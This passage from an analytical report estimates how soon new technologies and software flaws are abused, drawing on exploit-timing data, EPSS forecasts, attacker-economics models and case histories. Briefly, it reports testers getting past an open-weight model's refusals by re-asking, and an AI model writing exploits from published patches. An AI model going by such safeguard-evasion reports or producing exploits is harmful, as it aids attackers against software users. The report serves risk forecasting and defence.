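In Google's own data the distortion was in the opposite direction, because a few very slow attacks pulled up the mean lag in both 2018–19 and 2023. Metrick and colleagues found that attackers had used 58% of the 2018–19 flaws before a patch existed, so the median lag was already negative, although the mean was 63 days. The median was also negative in 2023, when 70% of the flaws were zero-days and the mean was still 5 days. The change from a positive to a negative mean therefore doesn't mark when it became normal for attacks to come before the patch.

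| | 2018–19 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Mean time to exploit | 63 days | 5 days |
| Flaws in the sample | 60 | 138 |
| Share that attackers used before a patch | 58% | 70% |
| Flaws that attackers first used after a patch | 25 | 41 |
| Share of those used within a week | 28% | 29% |
| Share of those used within a month | 64% | 56% |

The last three figures for 2018–19 are calculated from percentages that Metrick and colleagues report for a sample ending in September 2019. The sample sizes for 2023 come from Help Net Security's *Defenders must adapt to shrinking exploitation timelines*, and the shares within a week and within a month come from CPO Magazine. With only 25 and 41 flaws, the difference between 64% and 56% could easily be chance. Still, the mean fell by more than 90% without any sign that attackers had become quicker to use newly patched flaws in the first month.

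Slow attacks became rare. CPO Magazine notes that in earlier years at least a quarter of the flaws went more than six months before an attack, but only two n-days did in 2023.

Part of that change comes from the rules for choosing flaws. Metrick and colleagues included any flaw that attackers used, or that received a CVE number, between January 2018 and September 2019. Two of their flaws had CVE numbers from 2010 and 2012, but the first known attacks on them came in 2019. If the older one's patch had been available for eight years by then, that flaw alone would add almost 50 days to the mean of a 60-flaw sample, unless Google removes such outliers before averaging. The 2023 sample contains only flaws disclosed in 2023, and Google published its analysis in October 2024, so no lag in it could exceed 22 months. Similarly, the 2024 sample covers 112 flaws disclosed that year, according to Lammerts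 (2025), in *Understanding the new negative time-to-exploit*.

### How quickly do attacks come in other data?

In a competing series, from Flashpoint's *N-Day Vulnerability Trends*, the average time from disclosure to first observed attack fell even more steeply, from 745 days in 2020 to 44 days in 2025. If Flashpoint groups flaws by year of disclosure, much of that drop would appear even if attackers never changed their behaviour. Suppose they first attack half of their chosen flaws 10 days after disclosure and the other half after 1,000 days. By early 2026, an analyst can see both halves for flaws disclosed in 2020, so the mean is 505 days. For flaws disclosed in 2025, the later attacks haven't happened yet, so the mean is 10 days. Leaving out these later attacks, known as censored cases, makes the newest years look fastest.

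Flashpoint also found that n-days made up over 80% of the attacked flaws it tracked over four years, compared with only 30% of Google's 2023 sample. Google's investigators see many targeted break-ins by skilled groups, which probably explains part of the difference.

Other datasets use lists of flaws with confirmed attacks. The best known is the Known Exploited Vulnerabilities (KEV) list kept by CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency. *GitHub Engagement Signals for CVE Prioritization*, a 2026 study, explains that CISA started the list on 3 November 2021 and usually requires credible evidence of an attack, and that the security company VulnCheck keeps a similar list. CISA's list gives the day it added a flaw, not the day of the first attack, so lags calculated from it are upper limits.

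For severe flaws, the median time from publication to inclusion on CISA's list fell from 8.5 days in 2024 to 5.0 days in 2025, according to Rapid7's *Decoding the Accelerated Cyber Attack Cycle* (2026). The mean fell by more, from 61.0 to 28.5 days, again because of the slowest cases.

*Ties at the Top* (Martinuz and Ceravolo, 2026) avoids the problem of unequal waiting times by following every flaw for the same period. Of the flaws published between 17 March and 31 December 2025, CISA listed 132 within 210 days, and 70 of those, just over half, within the first week. The median lag to listing was therefore at most seven days, which agrees well with Rapid7's figure. For flaws published in the first three months of 2026, 27 of 44 listings came within a week. That share is a little higher, but the numbers are too small to show a trend.

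The 132 flaws were only about one in 290 of those published. Other estimates of the share that attackers use depend mostly on the standard of proof:

- Jacobs and colleagues' 6.4% includes any attempt that a sensor recorded, even if it failed or the target didn't have the flaw.
- Rapid7 confirmed attacks on 146 of roughly 18,100 severe flaws disclosed in 2025, or 0.8%.
- CISA's list had 1,513 entries by 2026, about 0.5% of all published flaws.

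The sensors' count probably overstates malicious attacks, because the sensors can't distinguish criminals from researchers testing systems. CISA's list is certainly too short, because Jacobs and colleagues found that it contained only 5.9% of the flaws with recorded exploitation attempts in December 2022. By any of these measures, the great majority of flaws have no known attacks, and a mean time to exploit excludes them.

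### Did AI cause the fall?

AI could shorten the time to exploit in two ways. It could help attackers work out from a patch how to attack computers that don't have it yet, which would speed up attacks on n-days. It could also help them find flaws nobody else knows about, which would produce more zero-days.

Neither effect is visible in Google's figures. In the first month after a patch, attackers were no quicker to use flaws in 2023 than in 2018–19. The number of zero-days hasn't surged either. Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues (2026) counted 100 in 2023, 78 in 2024 and 90 in 2025. *A review of zero-day in-the-wild exploits in 2023* (Stone and Sadowski, 2024) puts the record at 106, in 2021, the year before ChatGPT's release. Google's mean had also already fallen from 63 to 32 days in a period that ended a month after that release.

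The people who investigate break-ins don't think AI has contributed much to them. Kutscher (2026), in *M-Trends 2026*, writes that Mandiant does not consider 2025 the year when breaches were the direct result of AI, and that it attributes the vast majority of breaches to human and systemic failures. Rapid7 describes AI as amplifying methods that attackers already had. Both companies sell security services, so they have little to gain from playing down a new threat, which makes their assessments more believable. But an investigator who finds an attack program on a server usually can't tell whether a chatbot helped write it, so AI's contribution may be larger than investigators can detect.

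Other changes explain at least as much. Spies and criminals have turned to attacking the devices that connect a company's network to the internet, such as routers and VPN gateways. These devices often can't run ordinary security software, so an attacker with a zero-day can stay hidden for months. Almost half of the zero-days in 2025 were in products for businesses, the highest share Charrier and colleagues had recorded.

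Detection has improved as well. Google (2023) noted that the number of known zero-days rises when defenders find them sooner or more companies disclose attacks, even if attackers do nothing new. Better detection can also lower the mean time to exploit, because tracing a break-in to its start may move the date of the first known attack from after the patch to before it.

Growing coverage probably exaggerates the rise in Rapid7's figures too. Its count of severe new flaws with confirmed attacks rose from 7 in 2022 to 146 in 2025, but Google tracked at least 60 zero-days in 2022. Although some of those would not have counted as severe, Rapid7 must have missed many attacks in the early years.

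AI was therefore at most a minor cause of the fall up to 2025. These series end before the much stronger models of 2026 came into use, so tests of AI hacking ability are better evidence of what those models could do.

### How EPSS forecasts attacks

The Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS) estimates the probability that someone will try to attack a given flaw within the next 30 days. FIRST, an international association of security teams, publishes new scores every day for anyone to use. Companies need such forecasts because they can't fix every flaw. Jacobs and colleagues cite research that found the typical company fixed only about 15% of its open flaws in a month.

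The model learns from a table with a row for each flaw and a yes or no for each day, depending on whether any sensor recorded an attempt. Version 3, which Jacobs and colleagues describe in detail, drew on 6.4 million such attempts over six and a half years. It combines them with 1,477 facts about each flaw. More than 1,000 of these simply record which company made the software. Others include:

- the flaw's age, type and severity rating
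- whether anyone has published code for attacking it
- whether common hacking and scanning tools can find or use it
- whether it is on CISA's list
- how often people mentioned it on Twitter in the past 7, 30 and 90 days

Published attack code is useful evidence, but it doesn't reliably predict when attacks will begin. Metrick and colleagues list nine flaws that attackers apparently used within two days of someone publishing attack code. But Google's 2023 analysis found no consistent relationship between when code was published and when the first attack occurred.

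The model turns these facts into a probability using a long series of decision trees. Each tree sorts flaws by yes-or-no questions, and each new tree corrects some of the earlier trees' errors. For the final test, the researchers trained the model on data from November 2021 to October 2022. They then scored every flaw using only what was known on 1 December 2022 and compared the scores with the attacks of the next 30 days.

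Only about 4% of flaws saw an attempted attack that month, so a forecaster who always answered "no attack" would be right about 96% of the time without identifying a single attacked flaw. The researchers therefore used precision and recall instead of accuracy. Precision is the share of flagged flaws that attackers went on to use, and recall is the share of attacked flaws that the model had flagged.

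Flagging every flaw with a probability of at least 36% gave a precision of 78.5% and a recall of 67.8%. The model flagged about 6,700 flaws, and attackers tried to use about 5,300 of them. They also tried to use about 2,500 flaws that the model had not flagged.

A lower cut-off catches more attacks but creates more unnecessary work. At 8.8%, recall rose to 82%, but the list grew to almost 14,000 flaws, fewer than half of which attackers used. A company choosing by severity would have needed to fix about 110,000 flaws for the same recall, by fixing everything rated 7 or higher on the usual 0-to-10 severity scale, the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS).

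The probabilities themselves were also reliable. Among flaws with similar scores, the share that attackers used was close to the predicted share.

The model needs regular retraining. Empirical Security, which now develops the system, reports in *Introducing EPSS v4* that version 3's accuracy slipped slightly over two years. Version 4 followed in March 2025 and added data on attacks recorded by antivirus software and mentions of flaws on hundreds of websites. At a recall of about 75%, its precision was 47%, compared with 6% for choosing flaws with a severity of 7 or higher.

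The current version of EPSS, the fifth, came out on 15 June 2026 and covers more than 318,000 flaws, according to Empirical Security's *EPSS V5 Is Here*. On a measure that rewards ranking attacked flaws above the rest, it scored 0.633, while version 4 scored 0.514 on the same data. A random ranking would score about 0.025, and a perfect ranking would score 1.

### Why brand-new flaws are harder

Most of the flaws behind these results were not new. Sensors recorded attempts on almost 8,000 flaws in December 2022, nearly two-thirds as many as in the whole six and a half years, so attackers must have been returning to the same flaws month after month. The model had trained on many of them. A newly disclosed flaw has no such history, and often no published attack code or online discussion either.

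Martinuz and Ceravolo tested EPSS version 4 on newer flaws. They took the scores 30 days after each flaw's publication, selected the top 5%, and checked which flaws CISA added to its list during the following 180 days. For flaws from 2025, the top 5% by EPSS included 16 of the 40 that CISA later listed, while the top 5% by severity rating included only 5. For flaws from early 2026, the counts were 3 of 11 for EPSS and 4 of 11 for severity. The 2026 comparison means little, because so many flaws tied at a severity of 9.8 that the severity count could have been anything from 1 to 5, depending on how ties were broken.

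Recall for 2025 was 40%, well below version 3's 67.8%. Precision was under 1%, but that figure isn't comparable because CISA lists far fewer flaws than sensors detect being attacked.

The test also began too late for most of the listed flaws. By day 30, CISA had listed 92 of the flaws from 2025, more than twice as many as it would add in the next 180 days. Scoring earlier helps only a little. At day 7, EPSS selected 23 of the 60 flaws that CISA would list later, but CISA had already listed 70 others.

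CVE-2025-68613 shows how a flaw's score can change. It became public on 19 December 2025, and a week later EPSS put its chance of attack at 3.5%, which ranked it in the top 5% of new flaws. By day 30 its score was 63.8%, and CISA listed it on 11 March 2026. A company that repaired the highest-ranked 5% would have fixed the flaw in the first week, when a company that acted only on scores above 50% would still have ignored it.

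*Conflicting Scores, Confusing Signals* (Koscinski, Nelson and colleagues, 2025) found that fewer than 20% of the flaws on CISA's list had ever had an EPSS score above 50% before CISA added them, and concluded that EPSS rarely predicted attacks. The finding is a good reason not to wait for a high score. But when attackers use only a few flaws in a hundred, a good forecaster will give most flaws low probabilities, including many that are later attacked. How EPSS ranks flaws therefore matters more than whether a score passes 50%.

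Rapid7 argues that there is almost no time left to predict attacks. It counted flaws that had an EPSS score of at least 70% and no confirmed attack, and found 338 in 2024 and 65 in 2025. Faster attacks could explain the decline, but EPSS version 4 replaced version 3 in March 2025, so the two counts come partly from different models.

EPSS cannot predict zero-day attacks because it scores only published flaws. Most of the sensors also detect attacks by matching known patterns, which somebody has to write first. The earliest attacks on a new flaw may therefore be missing from the data that the model learns from, which makes them especially hard to predict.

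### What feature launches lack

EPSS works because its developers have thousands of attacked flaws to learn from and new outcomes every day. They can check within a month whether a forecast was right, and retrain the model when its accuracy drops. The CVE catalogue also includes the flaws that nobody attacked, so the base rate is easy to calculate, and it describes all flaws in roughly the same terms.

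New product features meet hardly any of these conditions. By Empirical Security's count, EPSS gets roughly 12,000 cases a month. If a company launched ten features a year and criminals abused every one, it would take 1,200 years to collect that many. No sensors record attempts to abuse a voice-cloning tool or a payment agent across all its users, and the first report may come from a victim or a journalist months later. Incident databases leave out the launches that led to no harm. A music player and an image generator have few measurable traits in common, so a model could learn little about one from the other. Forecasters can still estimate a probability from a handful of launches, but with much simpler methods and much wider margins of error.

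Marketplaces for agent skills most closely resemble the CVE catalogue. They hold tens of thousands of skills with upload dates and descriptions, so a model could in principle learn which new skills are likely to be malicious. But it would also need a reliable record of which skills were malicious, and the scanners that researchers have compared on ClawHub rarely all agree on that.

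## Why is abuse sometimes immediate, sometimes slow and sometimes absent?

Abuse starts quickly when a new feature gives abusers something they already want and leaves them little extra work to do. It starts slowly when they first have to build tools, reach victims or find a way to get paid. There may be little or no abuse if an older method works just as well. Forecasters have too few product launches to predict abuse from data alone, so they also need a theory of what causes it.

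### Cybercrime as a start-up

*Silicon den* (Anderson, Clayton and colleagues, 2021) treats cybercriminals as entrepreneurs and describes what a new kind of crime needs to grow. The infrastructure that makes the crime possible must exist first. Criminals then have to overcome barriers to entry, such as a skill they lack or an account they can't open. If the first attempts pay, they need a way to scale up, and bottlenecks may hold them back. Their growth also depends on whether defenders are weak, and it eventually reaches a limit, for example when they run out of easy victims.

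Unlike ordinary founders, a malware gang can't raise venture capital, so it has to pay for any new product out of its profits, according to the researchers' blog, Light Blue Touchpaper. That favours ideas that are cheap to try.

The malicious skills on ClawHub are a quick case and email spam is a slow one:

| Part of the framework | Malicious skills on ClawHub | Email spam |
|---|---|---|
| Preconditions | Agents on computers that held passwords and cryptocurrency, and malware for rent | A large public audience, which email lacked until the 1990s |
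| Barriers to entry | A GitHub account at least a week old | Access through an approved institution, and a ban on advertising |
| Ways to scale | A script that uploads hundreds of copies | Address-collecting programs and bulk-mail software |
| Bottlenecks | Each user had to follow the fake installation instructions | In 1978, a colleague typed in the addresses by hand |
| Weak defenders | No scanning of uploads until February 2026 | Strong at first, but weak once senders could switch providers |
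| Limits to growth | The number of people willing to install a stranger's skill | None visible before spam passed half of all email |

One determined person is enough for a first recorded abuse, so how soon it happens depends mostly on the preconditions and the barriers to entry. Large-scale abuse also requires a way to scale. On ClawHub, all of these conditions were met from the start, so large-scale abuse followed the first recorded case by only nine days. With email, the gap was up to 18 years because the audience and the bulk-mail software came later.

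The framework is better at explaining cases than at predicting them. Its six parts aren't weighted, so an analyst can nearly always find one that fits the outcome. The code registry npm had low barriers and weak defenders too, yet it went years without a recorded attack. Perhaps it lacked a precondition, since cryptocurrency was almost worthless when npm opened in 2010 and stealing from programmers' computers paid less. That is plausible, but people tend to find such explanations only after they know the outcome. A fair test would be to rate new features on all six parts at launch and later compare the ratings with the abuse that did or didn't follow.

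### Why criminals keep their old tools

Even a criminal who could use a new opportunity may have good reason to wait. Allodi, Massacci and Williams (2021), in *The Work‐Averse Cyberattacker Model*, consider an attacker who already has an exploit, a program that uses a software flaw to take over computers. Writing an exploit for a second flaw takes a lot of work, while maintaining the old one costs almost nothing. The old exploit earns less as people repair their computers, and the attacker replaces it only when its income has fallen far enough. Their formula for the waiting time is:

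**T = (1/δ) × ln[C/r − N × Δθ × δ/(λ + δ)]**

C is the cost of writing the new exploit, and r is the income from each computer it takes over. N is the number of potential targets, and Δθ is the additional share of them that the new exploit would reach. λ is the rate at which owners repair their computers, and δ measures how much less the attacker values future income than present income.

An attacker waits longer if the new exploit is expensive, and less if it pays well or reaches many new computers. A second exploit for the same version of the same program reaches no new computers, so mass attackers should seldom write one. If the cost of a new exploit falls to zero, the attacker has no reason to wait and might use any new flaw at once.

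Allodi and colleagues tested the model on records that the antivirus company Symantec gathered from more than a million computers, with up to three years of attacks on each. Because the records don't show when criminals wrote their exploits, the researchers measured the time between successive attacks on similar computers, which gave them 2.3 million observations. When two attacks came 1,000 days apart, the second used the same exploit about 20% of the time. The second attack became more likely to use a new flaw than the old one only after about 800 days.

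Internet Explorer 7 is an apparent exception to the model, because attackers used two flaws in the same version. The researchers looked at the public attack code and found that the second exploit was essentially the first with its parts rearranged and its variables renamed. Writing it took almost no work, so the case is consistent with the model.

The fitted equation accounts for only about 13% of the variation in how many computers each pair of attacks reached, and the records don't identify individual attackers. Allodi and colleagues accept that exploits might last so long because few people can write new ones, although they think the busy criminal market in exploits makes this unlikely. The model also covers only mass attackers, and spies who want a particular target behave differently.

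The model explains large-scale abuse better than first recorded abuse. If 999 of 1,000 attackers keep their old exploit, the remaining one's attack still counts as the first abuse. So most attackers can be slow to change even though CISA often lists a newly attacked flaw within a week of the flaw's publication.

Exploits have also become much cheaper since 2013, when Symantec's records end. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* describes a test from October 2026 in which the open-weight model GLM-5.3 turned published Firefox fixes into working exploits, for roughly $1,000 each, before users had received the update. This was a demonstration, and a criminal would still have to find victims and collect the money. But if the model of attackers' behavior is right, cheaper exploits will shorten the lag to large-scale abuse, and forecasts based on attackers' habits up to 2013 will overestimate that lag.

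### Does technology simply amplify intent?

By contrast, the computer scientist Kentaro Toyama argued in *Geek Heresy* (2015) that technology mainly amplifies what people already want to do and are able to do. He was not writing about lags, but his argument suggests that abuse should start as soon as a useful feature comes out, because the intent already exists. This fits well with the lags of a few days for voice cloning, DeepNude and Grok's image editing, but not with the slow uptake of chatbots on criminal forums.

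McQuade writes in *Technology-enabled Crime, Policing and Security* that criminals have always exploited new technology, but that successful ones are reluctant to change a method that works. He also distinguishes "adaptive" crimes, which are new variations on familiar crimes and fairly common, from truly new crimes, which are rare.

Many crimes that seem new are old. *A “sophisticated attack”?* (Collier and Clayton, 2022) describes how hackers stole customer data from the British internet provider TalkTalk in 2015. The company blamed very smart criminals using increasingly sophisticated attacks, but the hackers were teenagers using a technique older than they were. Collier and Clayton point out that almost everyone gains from exaggerating an attack's sophistication. Victims look less careless, the police have an excuse for not catching anyone, and security companies sell more products. The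 same incentives encourage people to blame the latest technology for ordinary crimes, which makes the recorded lag between a technology's release and its abuse too short.

How quickly abuse follows seems to depend largely on who the abusers are and what they want. People who made fake nudes or faked celebrities saying racist things had no existing business to protect, and the feature directly produced what they wanted. A fraud gang may lose existing income while it learns a new method, and even with a cloned voice, it still needs a victim and a bank account.

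Professional criminals can still abuse a new feature quickly if it lets them keep their old tools, as ClawHub did for people who already spread ordinary malware. A work-averse attacker would also move quickly in that situation.

### The flood of text that GPT-2 did not bring

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could write several paragraphs of fairly convincing English. OpenAI held back the full model because it feared that people would use it for fake news, impersonation and spam. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) describes the staged release that followed, in which OpenAI published larger versions one at a time, starting with one of 124 million parameters. In August, after releasing a version with 774 million, OpenAI planned to publish the full model within months unless abuse of that version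 or research by OpenAI's partners gave it a reason not to.

When OpenAI released the full GPT-2 model, with about 1.5 billion parameters, in November 2019, it reported no strong evidence of misuse. It had seen people discuss using GPT-2 for spam and phishing, but had found no actual cases. GPT-2 was therefore a censored case, with a lag of at least nine months.

The staged release can't be the main reason for the quiet. From November anyone could download the full model, and still no flood came.

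Another possibility is that the threat was overrated. In MIT Technology Review, Oren Etzioni, who then headed the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence, praised the gradual release but questioned "whether all the fanfare was warranted". GPT-2's output often became incoherent after a few paragraphs, but it was good enough for some kinds of abuse. In October 2019 Max Weiss, a student at Harvard, used it to write 1,001 comments on a proposed change to public health insurance in Idaho and submitted them to a US government website. Volunteers could not tell such comments from human ones. Weiss did this as a demonstration and told the agency which comments were his, but anyone with a political motive could have done the same.

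The best explanation is that the abuse came late. OpenAI had expected misuse to become more likely as generated text became more reliable and coherent, and that is what happened. After ChatGPT's release in November 2022, members of criminal forums used chatbots to fill blogs and write e-books in bulk. By May 2023 NewsGuard, a company that rates news websites, had identified 49 sites with largely AI-written articles, and by May 2025 it had found more than 1,200. Much of this is low-grade spam rather than fraud, but it is close to what people feared in 2019.

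NewsGuard's first count came three and a half years after GPT-2's full release and five months after ChatGPT's. Someone who declared the danger over in 2021 would have been right about GPT-2 but would have failed to foresee the abuse of later language models.

### Deepfakes in the 2024 elections

Many people expected deepfakes to disrupt the elections of 2024, when countries with about half the world's population voted. That January, experts in the World Economic Forum's yearly survey ranked misinformation and disinformation as the most serious global risk of the next two years.

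The fake Biden robocall alone took deepfakes past the threshold for large-scale abuse, but they remained a small part of election misinformation. Meta reported in December 2024 that AI content about elections, politics and social issues made up less than 1% of the misinformation its fact-checkers identified around major elections that year. Meta has an interest in a low figure, and fact-checkers see little of what people send each other privately. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, computer scientists at Princeton, independently reviewed 78 election deepfakes collected by the magazine *Wired* and concluded that half were not meant to deceive anyone.

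For the deceptive half, Kapoor and Narayanan argued that people could have made similar fakes cheaply without AI, for example by giving a real video a false caption. The bottleneck, to use *Silicon den*'s term, is reaching voters and getting them to believe the fake, and a better video generator helps little with that.

Safeguards may have prevented some abuse. OpenAI said that in the month before the election, ChatGPT refused more than 250,000 requests for pictures of the American candidates. But many of those requests were probably jokes, and anyone determined to deceive could have used an open-weight image generator. The authorities' response to the robocall may also have discouraged imitators, but nobody can measure how many.

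The abuse could still come late, as it did with GPT-2. The September 2026 campaign with cloned celebrity voices was only one case. But there is reason to expect election deepfakes to differ from GPT-2. GPT-2's main weakness was the quality of its text, which later models fixed. Election deepfakes were already convincing in 2024, so further improvements should matter less. On present evidence the threat was mostly overrated, although a well-timed fake in a close election could change that judgement.

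### Does withholding a model buy time?

A company that fears abuse can keep a model to itself or offer it only through a service it monitors. In *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, Commey (2026) argues that this delays only people who have no other way to get a similar model. A casual abuser can't steal the model or build a similar one, but a government agency might do either.

Commey assumes that each group finds a substitute at a constant rate of λ per year, so the probability that it has one after t years is 1 − e^(−λt). He uses illustrative rather than measured rates of 0.95 for sophisticated attackers, 0.70 for ordinary defenders and close to zero for casual abusers. At these rates, 61% of the sophisticated attackers and 50% of the defenders would have a substitute after one year. The restriction would therefore hold back casual abusers most, and it would hold back defenders slightly more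 than the sophisticated attackers it was aimed at.

Giving trusted defenders early access helps only if they put protections in place before attackers find a substitute. In another of Commey's examples, defenders take two years on average to do this, while attackers find a substitute in three months. A one-year head start then succeeds only 11% of the time, and even an unlimited one would hardly do better.

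The easiest substitute for most people is an open-weight model that has caught up with the closed ones. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a July 2026 analysis by Britain's AI Security Institute, estimates that open-weight models trail closed ones in hacking ability by four to seven months, down from six to ten months through most of 2025.

The range comes from two kinds of test. On 70 short hacking tasks, the open-weight model GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 from February, so it was four months behind. The other test was a simulated 32-step attack on a company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. No defenders tried to stop the simulated attack. AISI regards this comparison as weaker evidence because it used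 only a few such networks.

Other recent estimates range from two to seven months:

- Epoch AI found an average gap of four months in general ability for the first part of 2026.
- Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimated about 4.4 months, based on the length of the tasks that models can complete.
- Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, compared hacking ability in October 2026, using GLM-5.3.
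- Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, found that Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind in general ability when its weights became public on 4 November, while Amazon's Ergo was 175 days behind on 1 December.

The gap in hacking ability may not be shrinking steadily, since Barry's figure for October is at the upper end of AISI's range for July. But the two figures come from different tests, so they don't show that the gap grew. AISI also cautions that its result can't predict how soon open-weight models will match the large advances that closed models made in April 2026. All these figures count from the day a closed model became public, and Raschka notes that companies may have had equally good private models earlier.

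These gaps all run from one model's release to another's. They don't measure the lag to abuse, and there may be no abuse between the two releases. Suppose a closed model with a new hacking ability comes out on 1 January, and an open-weight model matches it on 1 June. The catch-up gap is five months, whenever abuse begins. If a criminal uses a stolen account to break into a company with the closed model on 20 January, the lag to first recorded abuse is 19 days. If nobody finds a profitable use for the ability until March of the next year, the lag is 14 months.

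The criminal behind the 2025 extortion campaign used Claude Code, a closed product, so he didn't have to wait for an open-weight equivalent. By contrast, no wave of abuse followed when two recent Brown University graduates released a copy of GPT-2 that they had trained themselves in August 2019, six months after OpenAI had withheld the full model.

The arrival of an open-weight equivalent still matters, because its developer can't recall it or ban an abuser. AISI found that safeguards hardly hindered its tests. DeepSeek V4-Pro sometimes refused a task, but the testers got past this by asking again a few times. Open-weight models can also be much cheaper to run. One attempt at the simulated network attack cost about $85 with either Claude model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, although DeepSeek's model did not get as far. Low prices matter most to criminals who want to attack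 thousands of targets, so withholding a model probably delays large-scale abuse more than it delays the first case.

### Factors that change the lag

| Factor | Effect on the lag | Supporting evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The feature's output is itself the harm | Shortens both lags | Good: fake nudes and abusive voice clips appeared within days of several releases |
| Criminals can use the feature with their existing tools | Shortens both lags | Fair: ClawHub's attackers spread ordinary malware within three weeks, but this is one marketplace |
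| Old tools still pay | Lengthens the lag to large-scale abuse, with little effect on the first case | Fair: Allodi and colleagues found the same exploits in about 20% of attacks 1,000 days apart |
| New tools are expensive to build | Lengthens both lags | Fair: attackers used a second Internet Explorer 7 flaw when the exploit cost almost nothing |
| Abusers can't reach many people cheaply | Lengthens the lag to large-scale abuse | Good: email spam became a mass business only with a large audience and bulk-mail software |
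| The output is unreliable | Lengthens both lags | Fair: AI-written spam spread after ChatGPT, not after GPT-2 |
| An older method works as well | Lengthens both lags, perhaps indefinitely | Fair: deepfakes were a small part of election misinformation in 2024 |
| Staff check submissions before publication | Probably lengthens both lags | Weak: Apple's store had a longer lag than Google's, but npm had no checks and a longer lag than either |
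| The developer withholds the model | Lengthens both lags for people without a substitute | Weak: open-weight models catch up in about two to seven months, but nobody has measured the effect on harm |

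## How can past lags be turned into a probability?

Sixteen features have release and abuse dates good enough to calculate with. If a new feature behaved like them, it would have about a 50% chance of recorded abuse within a year of release and about a 35% chance of large-scale abuse. Both figures are probably too high for an ordinary launch, because people mostly remember the launches that went wrong.

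### The dated cases

Where the sources give only an upper limit for a lag, the table uses that limit.

| Feature | Release | Lag to first recorded abuse | Lag to large-scale abuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Email | Early 1972 | 6 years | 24 years |
| Usenet | 1979 | 9 years | 14 to 15 years |
| iPod | November 2001 | 3 years | 4 years |
| PyPI | 2003 | 14 years | Censored at 14 years |
| Apple's App Store | July 2008 | 4 years | 7 years |
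| Android Market | October 2008 | 14 months | 28 months |
| npm | January 2010 | 7½ years | 8½ years |
| FakeApp | January 2018 | None: abuse came first | 11 months |
| GPT-2 | February 2019 | Censored at 9 months | Censored at 9 months |
| DeepNude | June 2019 | 4 days | 13 months |
| Stable Diffusion | August 2022 | Within a week | 13 months |
| ElevenLabs' voice cloning | January 2023 | 7 days | 12 months |
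| Claude Code | February 2025 | 6 months | 6 months |
| Sora 2 | September 2025 | Within a week | No count |
| Grok's image editing | December 2025 | 2 days | 3 days |
| ClawHub | January 2026 | 3 weeks | 1 month |

PyPI is censored for large-scale abuse because no source reports a large attack before the first malicious packages appeared in 2017. Sora 2 must be excluded from the large-scale calculation because nobody counted the harmful videos, and entering it as either abused or harmless would be a guess.

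The 24-year lag for email is based on evidence from slightly before AOL's complaint of January 1996. Garfinkel's *SPAM KING!* describes Jeff Slaton, who began spamming in July 1995 and soon offered to send advertisements to more than six million people for $425 a mailing. He may have exaggerated, but reaching even a tiny fraction of that number would pass the threshold.

The set of past lags excludes ChatGPT and British mobile phones because no source gives a date for the first abuse of either. It also excludes Cline's bug-sorting agent because it was never a product for the public. Software flaws are left out because they have their own, far larger dataset, which EPSS already uses for forecasts.

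A censored case can later become a case of abuse. In summer 2011, AppleInsider's *Lookout, Retrevo warn of growing Android malware epidemic* reported that Apple's store contained no known malware or spyware. A table compiled then would have listed the store as censored at three years. After Find and Call appeared a year later, the store would have counted as a case of abuse.

### The Kaplan-Meier estimator

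In 1958 Edward Kaplan and Paul Meier published a way to estimate survival from incomplete observations, and medical researchers now use it routinely. D'Arrigo, Leonardis and colleagues (2021) explain in *Methods to Analyse Time-to-Event Data* that it works for any event with a date, not only death. Here the event is the first recorded abuse of a feature, and the feature "survives" until then.

The calculation moves from one abuse date to the next. Just before each date, n features are still under observation and free of abuse. On that date d of them see their first abuse, so the share that escapes is 1 − d/n. Multiplying these shares gives the estimate:

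**S(t) = the product of (1 − d/n) over all abuse dates up to t**

S(t) is the probability that a feature is still free of abuse at time t after release, and 1 − S(t) is the probability of abuse by then. A censored feature counts in n until observation stops and then drops out, so the estimate uses only the period in which the feature was observed.

For first recorded abuse, six of the sixteen features saw abuse within a week:

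| Time since release | n | d | 1 − d/n | S(t) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 week | 16 | 6 | 10/16 | 0.625 |
| 3 weeks | 10 | 1 | 9/10 | 0.563 |
| 6 months | 9 | 1 | 8/9 | 0.500 |
| 14 months | 7 | 1 | 6/7 | 0.429 |
| 3 years | 6 | 1 | 5/6 | 0.357 |
| 4 years | 5 | 1 | 4/5 | 0.286 |

Between six and 14 months, n falls by one for Claude Code's abuse and by one more when GPT-2 leaves the sample at nine months. The median lag is six months, when S(t) reaches one half.

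The large-scale calculation starts with fifteen features, since Sora 2 has no count:

| Time since release | n | d | 1 − d/n | S(t) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 days | 15 | 1 | 14/15 | 0.933 |
| 1 month | 14 | 1 | 13/14 | 0.867 |
| 6 months | 13 | 1 | 12/13 | 0.800 |
| 11 months | 11 | 1 | 10/11 | 0.727 |
| 12 months | 10 | 1 | 9/10 | 0.655 |
| 13 months | 9 | 2 | 7/9 | 0.509 |
| 28 months | 7 | 1 | 6/7 | 0.436 |
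| 4 years | 6 | 1 | 5/6 | 0.364 |

The median here is 28 months, but one more early case would have cut it by more than a year, because the curve is at 0.509 after 13 months. Both curves continue beyond four years, but the later steps depend on a few old products.

The method changes the estimate little because so few cases are censored. The estimated chance of a first recorded abuse within two years is 57%, compared with 60% if GPT-2 is dropped and 56% if it is treated as permanently safe. The correction would matter much more in a list with many recent launches that have no recorded abuse yet.

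### How uncertain are the estimates?

| Time since release | Chance of first recorded abuse (95% range) | Chance of large-scale abuse (95% range) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 44% (23–67%) | 13% (4–38%) |
| 1 year | 50% (28–72%) | 35% (15–60%) |
| 2 years | 57% (33–79%) | 49% (26–73%) |
| 5 years | 71% (45–88%) | 64% (38–83%) |

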